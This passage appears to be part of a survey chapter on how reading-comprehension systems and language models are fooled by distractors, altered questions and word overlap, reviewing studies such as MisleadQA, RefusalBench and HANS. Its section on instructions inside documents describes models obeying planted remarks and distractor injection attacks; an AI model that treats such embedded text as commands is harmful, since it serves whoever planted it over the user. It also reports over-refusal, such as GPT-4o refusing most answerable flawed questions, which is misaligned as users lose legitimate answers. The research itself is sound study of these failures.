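- **Text that contains an instruction or a task.** A document includes a note asking its reader to do something else. A model that obeys the note has confused data with commands, although it may have understood every word.

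Only text that resembles the question tests for the word-matching failure of 2017.

### A true statement about the wrong year

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared true but inapplicable statements with false ones on 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with three short passages. One gives the correct answer, and another truthfully describes a different year, place or entity. The third falsely presents the value from that other case as the answer, for example by giving California's 2016 wage as its 2015 wage. Both misleading passages support the same wrong option. The model can also choose "insufficient information".

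They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong option:

| Passages in the prompt | Misleading passage is true but inapplicable | Misleading passage is false |
|---|---|---|
| misleading passage only | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| both, correct passage first | 0.5% | 3.9% |
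| both, misleading passage first | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The prompts that pair a correct passage with a true but inapplicable one are most similar to AddSent, which also leaves the correct answer in the text. These prompts misled the newer models on about 1 in 100 questions, whereas AddSent roughly halved the scores of 2017 systems. The comparison favours the newer models because they already knew the answers, each passage explicitly states the year or place it concerns, and nobody searched for wording that would fool them.

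When the inapplicable passage was the only one, the models often failed to detect the mismatch. When asked separately whether such passages applied to the question, they correctly rejected only 62%. Even when a model had rejected a passage, it chose the wrong option 20% of the time. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the problem, switching its answer on 73% of questions, compared with 16% to 26% for the other five models.

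The results for false passages are harder to interpret. A model that follows the only passage it has been given, even a false one, is arguably behaving correctly, and this is the opposite of what attestation bias would predict. When the correct passage is present too, the two contradict each other, and Jia and Liang would have rejected such a distractor as incompatible with the correct answer. The error rate then depends more on which passage a model follows than on how well it reads. The models chose the false answer about ten times as often when the false passage came first, though still on fewer than half of the questions. Both passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and either its order or its closeness could explain the difference.

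Conflicting text also makes models less accurate when it is mixed in with retrieved documents. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that one conflicting document lowered a model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 35.1% to 22.8%.

Wang and colleagues also told their models to use only passages that applied to the question, and to abstain if there were none or if they conflicted. When the only passage was inapplicable, the share of wrong switches fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, while abstentions, which the instruction required in that case, rose from 12% to 78%. But when the correct passage was also present, the share of correct answers fell from 98.8% to 93.8%, so the instruction also made the models too cautious.

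### Does resemblance to the question make a distractor more harmful?

In 2017, AddAny hurt performance far more than AddCommon because it could use words from the question. If language models share this weakness, a distractor that resembles the question should hurt them more than an unrelated one of the same length.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested how distracting documents affect models, using 270 questions about long documents. Each model received the source document alone or with two or four others. Related documents cover the same topic as the source but do not contain the answer. Unrelated documents are the related documents for other questions, so both groups come from the same pool and have similar page counts.

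| Documents added to the source | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| two related | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| two unrelated | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| four related | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| four unrelated | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Related documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by three to four points more than unrelated ones did, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the results for the two document-set sizes. For the other two models, the more harmful type depended on the number of documents. The prompts with related documents were also about 6% to 11% longer, which could explain part of these small differences.

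Search rankings offer another way to measure resemblance. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question q and a passage p, with the instruction to abstain if the passage did not contain the answer. They define the distracting effect of a passage without the answer as

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

A passage scores 1 if it always leads the model to answer and 0 if it never does. Passages were discarded if they contained the correct answer or if an entailment model judged that they entailed a sentence stating it.

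Among the passages that remained, those that the search program ranked higher were more distracting for all seven models, which had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Re-ranking the results with a second program made the top passages even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that a passage that misleads the search program can also mislead the model that reads it. If so, better search will bring in more harmful distractors along with more of the right documents.

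A language model wrote some of the distractors. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, one distractor gives the birth date of his son Robert Todd Lincoln. This is very close to AddSent, except that the sentence is true and sounds natural.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared distractors across 11 datasets and seven reasoning models. They added a random document, a random chat history or a related distractor that a language model had written for the question. The effect varied by task, for example between MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine facts from several passages, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

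| Model | MuSiQue: no distractor | MuSiQue: random document | MuSiQue: related | AIME: no distractor | AIME: random document | AIME: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 73.3% | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% | 76.0% | 69.8% | 41.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
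| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 64.0% | 22.2% | 56.0% | 46.2% | 45.2% |

On MuSiQue, all seven models did worse with the related distractor than with the random document, often by a wide margin. On AIME, three of the seven did better with the related distractor. So did DeepSeek-R1 on MultihopRAG, which, like MuSiQue, requires combining documents. A random document cut its accuracy from 70.0% to 41.0%, while a related distractor cut it only to 63.3%.

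The large losses on MuSiQue may not all come from resemblance. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped to solve a problem, which doesn't rule out ones that assert a false answer. Their headline figure, a loss of up to 80%, also needs some care. It comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters and is based on the harmonic mean of its 11 scores:

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

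A single very low score drags this average down. The model scored 0.8% on one of the tool-use tasks, so its average could not have exceeded 11 × 0.8% = 8.8%, however well it did on the rest.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the distractors into five groups by how similar their sentence vectors were to the question's. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. But the groups combine random documents, chat histories and specially written distractors, so the most similar group may differ from the others in more than similarity.

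In most of these comparisons, a distractor does more harm when it resembles the question, as it did in 2017. But the researchers measured resemblance by topic, search rank or sentence vectors, not by shared words. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, come closer to the older attacks by choosing distractors with BM25, a search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the question. On questions that people had typed into Google, one such distractor lowered the accuracy of a 1.9-billion-parameter model from 49.2% to 44.7%, and four lowered it to 37.8%. The study did not test unrelated passages for comparison, so the shared words may not have caused the loss. No study here isolates the effect of shared words the way the comparison of AddAny with AddCommon did.

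### Unrelated text and hidden changes of answer

Studies disagree about whether completely unrelated text harms performance. Amiraz and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which random passages did not make answers worse. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most models still reliably followed a four-step deduction among 32 irrelevant rules, and even with 128 the lowest results were 80%. In *URAG* (2026), by contrast, adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones clearly reduced accuracy for most systems on two of three tasks.

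Average accuracy may be the wrong thing to look at, because it can stay the same while many individual answers change. Here is a made-up example with five questions. A model answers each question many times, first without any added text and then with it:

| Question | Correct without added text | Correct with added text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | −60 |
| B | 20% | 80% | +60 |
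| C | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The average suggests that the text had no effect, although the model now usually gets question A wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two other measures. If Δᵢ is the change on question i and N is the number of questions, then

instability = (1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|

In the example, this is (60 + 60) / 5 = 24 points. The second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the questions with the largest losses. Zhang and colleagues use the worst 10%. With five questions, we take the worst 20%, which is just question A, and get 60 points.

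They tested eight models on four sets of exam and factual questions, with about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings in front of each question. A model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next anyway, so they estimated this variation from repeated runs without the added text and subtracted it. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU:

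| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The average score for gpt-4.1 did not change, but the model lost about 20 points on the most affected questions. These questions also differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged zero, so nobody could have identified the fragile questions by inspecting them.

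Word matching explains little about these errors, since the added strings share hardly any words with the question or the answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the new errors of gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, and 62% were mistakes in calculation, while only 6% came from solving the wrong problem. Similarity in format may still play a part. Of four kinds of added text, a history of other exam questions and answers was closest in format to the task and caused the most instability.

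Reasoning before answering reduced the problem. When Zhang and colleagues had gpt-4.1 work through each question step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its loss on the worst questions from 19.7 to 6.4. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer among distractors, which seems to conflict with this result. But their finding is a correlation, and a hard question can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning directly, which is better evidence of its effect, at least for meaningless text. Reasoning may help less against related distractors, because they give a model more to reason about.

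### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside several open models for the cause of such errors. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". For every possible next word, a model computes a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. The table shows how the logit of "Berlin" changes when another text comes first:

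| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France resembles the question far more than the one about computers does, yet it helps, probably as a worked example that shows the model the task is to name a capital. This is a single example with models that only continue a text, but it shows that a passage's resemblance to the question is not always harmful.

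The sentence about computers reduces support for "Berlin" even though it doesn't suggest another capital. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. Each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so when these heads give some to the irrelevant sentence, they pass on less from the question. The information about Germany is still there, but less of it contributes to the answer. Words such as "computers" also gain support, but this accounts for little of the direct loss for "Berlin".

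This explanation suggests a remedy. If a head gives a share a of its attention to the added text, its output is P + U, where P comes from that text and U from everything else. Blocking the head's access to the added text removes P and redistributes the attention, so the output becomes

U / (1 − a)

With a = 0.2, for example, the contribution from everything else grows by 25%.

Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, in each of four models. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy that the models had lost to distractors on two sets of arithmetic problems and two question answering datasets. On HotpotQA, a question answering dataset where the distractors are Wikipedia paragraphs, it recovered 48.5%. The models could still use helpful text, because the blocked heads are largely different from those that retrieve answers from the prompt. The method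 requires access to a model's internals, so ordinary users of commercial models can't use it.

### When a document contains an instruction

A model can also fail by treating part of a document as a request. Su, Xu and colleagues tested this in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) with ordinary tasks such as translation and information extraction. Each text contains three harmless remarks that look like instructions, of the kind that editors and software leave in real documents. A model passes only if it completes the user's task in the right format and acts on none of the remarks.

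Larger models did worse. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the tests, and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Su and colleagues found that larger models tend to read structure into a document and then act on remarks they should have ignored. Reasoning made the smaller Qwen3 models worse but helped the larger ones that activate only some of their parameters at a time.

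Following a stray remark in the input is almost the opposite of the word-matching failure. BiDAF chose the sentence about Jeff Dean because it did not identify what the sentence was about. A model that follows a stray remark has usually interpreted it correctly, but wrongly treats it as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. A model that interprets text better may therefore be more at risk, unless its developers have also trained it to distinguish the user's request from the text it is given to read.

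Deliberate attacks exploit the same confusion. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated tasks hidden in the prompt caused a fairly small drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on a general knowledge test but reduced DeepSeek-R1's to almost zero.

### Can training make models ignore distractors?

Lee and colleagues compared four remedies: better prompts, programs that reorganise the context, fine-tuning on examples with distractors, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They also tried a version of reinforcement learning with an extra reward when the model picks out the useful information in its reasoning. Reorganising the context made little difference, partly because it sometimes removed information that the model needed. These are the averages over all 11 datasets with related distractors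 for two of the models:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| prompting | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| fine-tuning | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| reinforcement learning with the extra reward | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made the models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting other skills. Rewarding only the final answer has a different weakness, because a model can earn the reward by remembering the answer instead of finding it in the text. The extra reward addresses this weakness, but the smaller model's accuracy on MuSiQue still rose only from 17.5% to 20.5%.

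Other developers have had more success with fine-tuning. Amiraz and colleagues trained models on the most distracting passages they could find or generate, and these models answered up to 7.5% more accurately than models trained on ordinary search results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's score on factual questions by 30% to 40%, compared with no documents. After training on questions with irrelevant context, the loss fell to 10%. But the training examples and the test share a format, and BiDAF's retraining on AddSent showed that results from such a test can be misleading. A test with other kinds of distractors, or with distractors in other positions, would show whether the model had learned to judge relevance.

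## Why do systems give the same answer when the question has changed?

Distractors and synonym swaps don't change the correct answer. To test directly for overstability, an attacker instead changes the question enough that the old answer is no longer correct, then looks for cases where the system still gives it.

### Cutting a question down to one word

The simplest way to change a question is to delete words from it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from a question one at a time for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, a method they call input reduction. Input reduction removes words whose deletion has little effect on the model's confidence, whereas TextFooler starts with the word whose deletion lowers it most.

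In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" DrQA, a recurrent network, answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

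On average, the program cut SQuAD questions to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5 words without changing the prediction. People answering a sample of SQuAD questions scored an F1 of 80.6% with the full question and 31.7% with the reduced one. They also found the reduced questions hardly more meaningful than questions randomly cut to the same length.

Another passage names the places where the Panthers and the Broncos practised before a Super Bowl. The question asks where the Broncos practised, and the program removed "Broncos" first. Nobody can then tell which team the question is about, but DrQA's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

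Welbl and colleagues object that such fragments are unnatural, so it is unclear what a model should do with them. The fragment "did", for example, has no correct answer. DrQA had to pick some span because it was trained only on questions that have answers, so the fault is its high confidence rather than its choice of span.

Feng and colleagues give a similar explanation, that ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about meaningless input. They fine-tuned DrQA to spread its probability over many answers when it received a reduced question. After that, the program could shorten questions to only 5.0 words on average, and it cut the Tesla question no further than "spend Astor money on?" Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

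### Changing a name in the question

Welbl and colleagues avoid the problem of fragments by replacing words instead of deleting them. They attacked a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which can abstain. Their program swaps names for other names of the same type, or words for others of the same part of speech:

1. It takes a question that the model answers with a span and records the probability of that answer.
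2. It replaces one name with each of η names, drawn at random from a list that averages about 5,000 per type.
3. It runs the model on the new questions. The attack succeeds if P(same answer | new question) > P(same answer | old question) for any of them.
4. Otherwise it keeps the five questions with the highest probabilities and makes another replacement in each, for up to ρ rounds.

Beam search keeps several candidates at each step. With five candidates, the program runs the model at most 5 × ρ × η times per question, or 7,680 times if ρ is 6 and η is 256.

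One passage reports that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99. It should have abstained, since the passage does not mention Oppenheimer.

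The rise of 0.01 in probability is enough for the attack to count as a success. The measure is strict in that the attack would not have counted if the probability had fallen to 0.97, even though the answer would have been just as wrong.

It is lenient in other respects, because the new question may not need a different answer. Welbl and colleagues therefore read 100 successful attacks of each type. They judged 84% of the name swaps valid. One valid swap changed the United States to Tuvalu in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. Of the word swaps, they judged only 51% valid, while 24% made no sense ("Who built the monks?"), 15% still had the same answer and 10% were ungrammatical.

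Multiplying each success rate by the valid share gives a rough corrected rate:

| Model | What the program replaced | Success rate | Valid share | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | names | 54.7% | 84% | 46% |
| BERT | other words | up to 95% | 51% | up to 48% |
| RoBERTa | names | 34.5% | 84% (assumed) | 29% |

Replacing words looked far more effective than replacing names, but nearly all of that advantage came from invalid questions. The corrected rates may be somewhat low because the search stops at its first success, so it can find an invalid attack on a question and miss a valid one. Even so, BERT gave its original answer to a valid but unanswerable question in nearly half of the cases.

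That does not mean BERT would fail on half of such questions from ordinary users, because the program could try thousands of versions to find one failure. When Welbl and colleagues searched among existing questions instead of generating new ones, they rarely succeeded. In one extreme case, though, BERT answered "Catholic orthodoxy" with a probability of 0.78 when asked what religion the Normans were, and with a probability of 0.84 when asked about proof systems in computer science.

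### Which part of the question does the model use?

A question word such as "who" or "when" indicates what type of answer to look for. If a passage contains only one date, a system can answer any "when" question about it without reading further. "What" leaves the type more open, and "what" questions were harder to attack. They made up 42% of the questions that the program attacked successfully and 56% of the others.

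Welbl and colleagues then tested whether training data can cause the fault. They trained a smaller BERT model on passages that each contained only one span of the right type, and tested it on passages with several. They also trained a version with added unanswerable questions, made by swapping names. For comparison, they mixed the two kinds of passage so that training and test data were alike. These are the F1 scores:

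| Training data | Person | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| one candidate per passage | 63.1% | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| one candidate per passage, plus altered questions | 66.6% | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| both kinds of passage | 78.1% | 81.7% | 80.5% |

The first model could answer its training questions from the question word alone, and it did poorly when it had to choose between candidate answers. Training on the altered questions recovered some of the lost accuracy, because a model that ignores the names gets those questions wrong. This is good evidence that a system can become overstable simply because it could answer its training questions without using most of the words in them.

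Questions with place names were especially vulnerable. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble telling countries and cities apart because it represents them in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues made a similar argument about "America" and "Canada". This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also fails to distinguish dissimilar things, such as a fort and a physicist.

BERT and RoBERTa share many weaknesses. When the attack succeeded against RoBERTa, it also succeeded against BERT in 90.7% of cases, but the exact altered question that misled RoBERTa misled BERT in only 17.5% of cases.

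### Training a model to reject near misses

As a defence, Welbl and colleagues added questions with swapped names, labelled unanswerable, to the training data of the large BERT model. They chose the new names either at random (data augmentation) or by searching for names that misled the model at that point in its training (adversarial training).

| Training | Attack success rate | F1, answerable questions | Correct abstentions, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
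|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

Random replacement protected the model better than the search did, perhaps because adversarial training fitted the model too closely to the attacks it had seen. Neither defence depended on memorising names. When the attacker used only names absent from the added questions, the success rates were 20.7% and 23.8%, compared with 51.7% after ordinary training.

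Augmentation also lowered the score on answerable questions by nearly five points. Part of its success may therefore come from the model abstaining more often, which lowers the attack's success rate even if the model's comprehension hasn't improved. But abstaining can't raise the score on a test where every question has an answer. The passages with several candidates are such a test, and so is AddSent, where augmentation raised the score by about four points, as mentioned earlier. The model must have become better at telling right spans from wrong ones.

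This makes sense because both attacks create a mismatch between the name in the question and the name in the text. The first changes the question to ask about Oppenheimer when the passage is about Fort Caroline. The second keeps the original question about the fort but adds a distractor to the passage, which might say what Oppenheimer was renamed to. In both cases, a system has to notice that the names differ although the rest of the wording matches. The gain may have been small because the training swapped only names, while AddSent also replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites.

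Zhou and colleagues built such a comparison into the system. For each possible answer, their program pairs the names and dates in the sentence containing it with those in the question and looks up each pair in a database of word relations. A pair counts +1 if the two mean the same and −1 if they differ, and the weighted sum raises or lowers the answer's probability. If the question is about Canada and the sentence is about America, the pair counts against "New York". The database can also equate "1790s" with "nineties", so the same step helps to prevent oversensitivity to paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues report that the method made models, including BERT, more robust to both kinds of change.

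### Contrast sets: changing the answer by hand

People can make subtler changes than a program that swaps names. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers made small edits to existing test items that usually changed the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers did not run a model while editing, because this would have biased the edits towards that model's mistakes.

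One passage describes Matt Helm's assignment "to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who is armed with the gadgets. The edited passage reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the answer changes from Helm to Tung-Tze. In other items, the editors changed "shortest" to "longest" or reversed the order of two events.

Their strictest measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. These are the results for five question answering datasets and one of film reviews. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for the other two:

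| Dataset | What it tests | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref | whom or what a phrase refers to | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| ROPES | applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
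| IMDb | sentiment of reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |

The score fell least on sentiment, but Gardner and colleagues warn that the models, edits and set sizes differ too much for a direct comparison. A set with five versions is harder to get entirely right than a set with two. Some edited items were also harder for people, whose score fell by 6.8 points on Quoref, compared with 15.1 for the model, but by only 0.4 points on the reviews.

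We can roughly estimate overstability from the reviews. There are only two labels and each edit reverses the correct one, so a model that gets exactly one version right must have given both versions the same label. BERT failed on at least one version in about 22% of the pairs. It mislabelled only about 6% of the original reviews, so it got both versions wrong in at most about 6% of the pairs and must have repeated its label in at least about 16%. We can't infer this from the scores in question answering, because a model that gets the edited item wrong may have switched to a new wrong span.

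### Do language models reject questions that have no answer?

Language models can generate any reply, including that a question has no answer. Whether they do depends on the model and on what is wrong with the question.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the work of Welbl and colleagues. The study started from 100 questions, each with a passage, that all its leading models answered correctly. Language models then altered the question or the passage, for example by removing a needed fact or adding a false assumption. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample of the altered items. Each tested model had to answer or give the right reason for refusing. The best, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly refused 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. On a second set, where each question came with several documents, the best score was 47.4%.

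Those figures understate how often models detect a problem, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as an error. GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but gave the right reason for only 54.1% of them. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, which contained a minor flaw that a careful reader could resolve. GPT-4o therefore refused too readily, which is the opposite of BERT's fault.

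Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and several with false assumptions. They made some new items by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. This resembles input reduction, except that a reader can see that information is missing, so the right response is clearly to abstain. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason before answering abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. These two models often invented the missing facts, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

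In one test, reasoning made models somewhat more likely to reject false claims. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests, from neutral questions to demands for an article defending the claim. With reasoning, GPT-5 Mini rejected 68.3% of the false claims, up from 63.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 73.7%, up from 68.6%. Even with reasoning, the six models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims.

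The two results are compatible. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models take a definite position more often, which helps when they should contradict the user but hurts when they should say that nobody can tell. Their requests also came without a passage, so a model could fail because it did not know the facts, whereas BERT only had to compare the question with the passage it was given.

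Models from different developers vary widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. According to Arena, a site that compares language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions in BullshitBench v2 (2026), a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, and Mistral Large only 2%. More reasoning did not reliably help. Training seems to matter more than size. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with only 3 billion parameters, trained specifically to abstain, matched or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions.

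A model that objected to every question would score 100% on a test containing only nonsense questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) therefore also uses ordinary questions to test methods for catching false assumptions. In almost every setting, methods that rejected more false assumptions also rejected more true ones.

Whether checking a question's assumptions helps overall depends on how often they are false. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of 100 real user questions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions in one dataset without any documents, it rejected 92.3% of the false ones but also 26.0% of the true ones. If 1,000 questions each contained one assumption, and 130 of those assumptions were false, the model would correctly reject about 120 false assumptions and wrongly reject about 226 true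 ones at those rates. When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13% figure, no method did better than asking the model to answer the question directly.

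## Does reliance on shared words disappear with larger models or different training?

The systems that failed HANS in 2019 were small by later standards, and they had learned entailment from a dataset in which word matching mostly works. Researchers have tried both larger models, which should do better with the same data if size was the problem, and better data, which should help even a small model if the data was the problem.

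### HEUR, a measure of reliance on overlap

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested encoders of several sizes on items whose two texts share most of their words. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the correct answer for some of these items and the wrong answer for the others. Their measure, HEUR, is the difference between the two accuracies:

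HEUR = (accuracy where the heuristic is right) − (accuracy where it is wrong)

A model that always follows the heuristic has a HEUR of 100, and one that ignores it should score about 0. After one pass through MNLI's training data, BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions, got 97.3% of the entailed pairs and 3.6% of the non-entailed pairs right on the overlap part of HANS, so its HEUR was 97.3 − 3.6 = 93.7.

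The table shows how HEUR changes with model size and the number of passes. Each accuracy is the median of six training runs. The last column is the average of the two HANS accuracies, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS overlap, follows | HANS overlap, does not follow | HEUR | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50.5% |
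| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | 59.4% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 | 96.0% |

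(Bandel and colleagues print 4.2 as the last HEUR score, but their two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

Larger models and longer training both lowered HEUR. From the first row to the last, it fell by more than 86 points while MNLI accuracy rose by only 5.5, so the ordinary test barely reflects the change. Longer training may help if the model has to learn from MNLI's few hundred counterexamples, because it sees each one only once per pass through the data.

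However, a model can have a low HEUR without reading better. BERT-base's HEUR fell from 93.7 to 18.5, while its average accuracy on these pairs rose by only about two points. It no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it was close to guessing. A much smaller BERT, with 11 million parameters, had a HEUR of 28.4 and an average accuracy of 49.5%. Only the larger BERT and the two RoBERTa models had both a low HEUR and a clear gain in accuracy.

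BERT-base and RoBERTa-base are about the same size, but after six passes BERT-base got 43.5% of the non-entailed pairs right and RoBERTa-base got 76.8%. RoBERTa's developers pretrained it on far more text, which seems to have mattered at least as much as size.

### Paraphrases and unanswerable questions

The same measure gives a less encouraging result on PAWS, a 2019 test by Zhang, Baldridge and He in which a system has to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. They generated the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and people then filtered the results. Swapping "study" and "job" in "What should I prefer study or job?" keeps the meaning, but swapping "bad" and "good" in "Can a bad person become good?" changes it.

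Bandel and colleagues trained models on ordinary Quora question pairs and tested them on the part of PAWS that comes from the same source. They also made a small test for question answering, ALSQA. For this, people reworded 365 questions from SQuAD 2.0 so that nearly all their content words occur in the passage, without changing what each question asks. The system then decides whether the passage answers the question. These are the HEUR scores:

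| Test | Model | Base, 1 pass | Base, 6 passes | Large, 1 pass | Large, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | RoBERTa | 84.4 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA | 71.8 | 54.4 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA | 37.1 | 35.9 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

On ALSQA, the larger model relied on overlap about half as much, while longer training made almost no difference. On PAWS, longer training helped, but larger models did not consistently do better. The best of them, ELECTRA-large, got 56.6% of the pairs right. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, because only about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases.

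RoBERTa-large got 92.4% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right after training on MNLI, but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS after training on Quora questions. PAWS may simply be harder, but the contrast also suggests that the same pretrained model can learn to rely on shared words in one task but not in another.

### Why a larger model might need fewer counterexamples

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare cases. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles too new to be in the models' training text and had several versions of GPT-2, an older language model, rank them by probability. They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted missing words in the most and least probable fifths, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.

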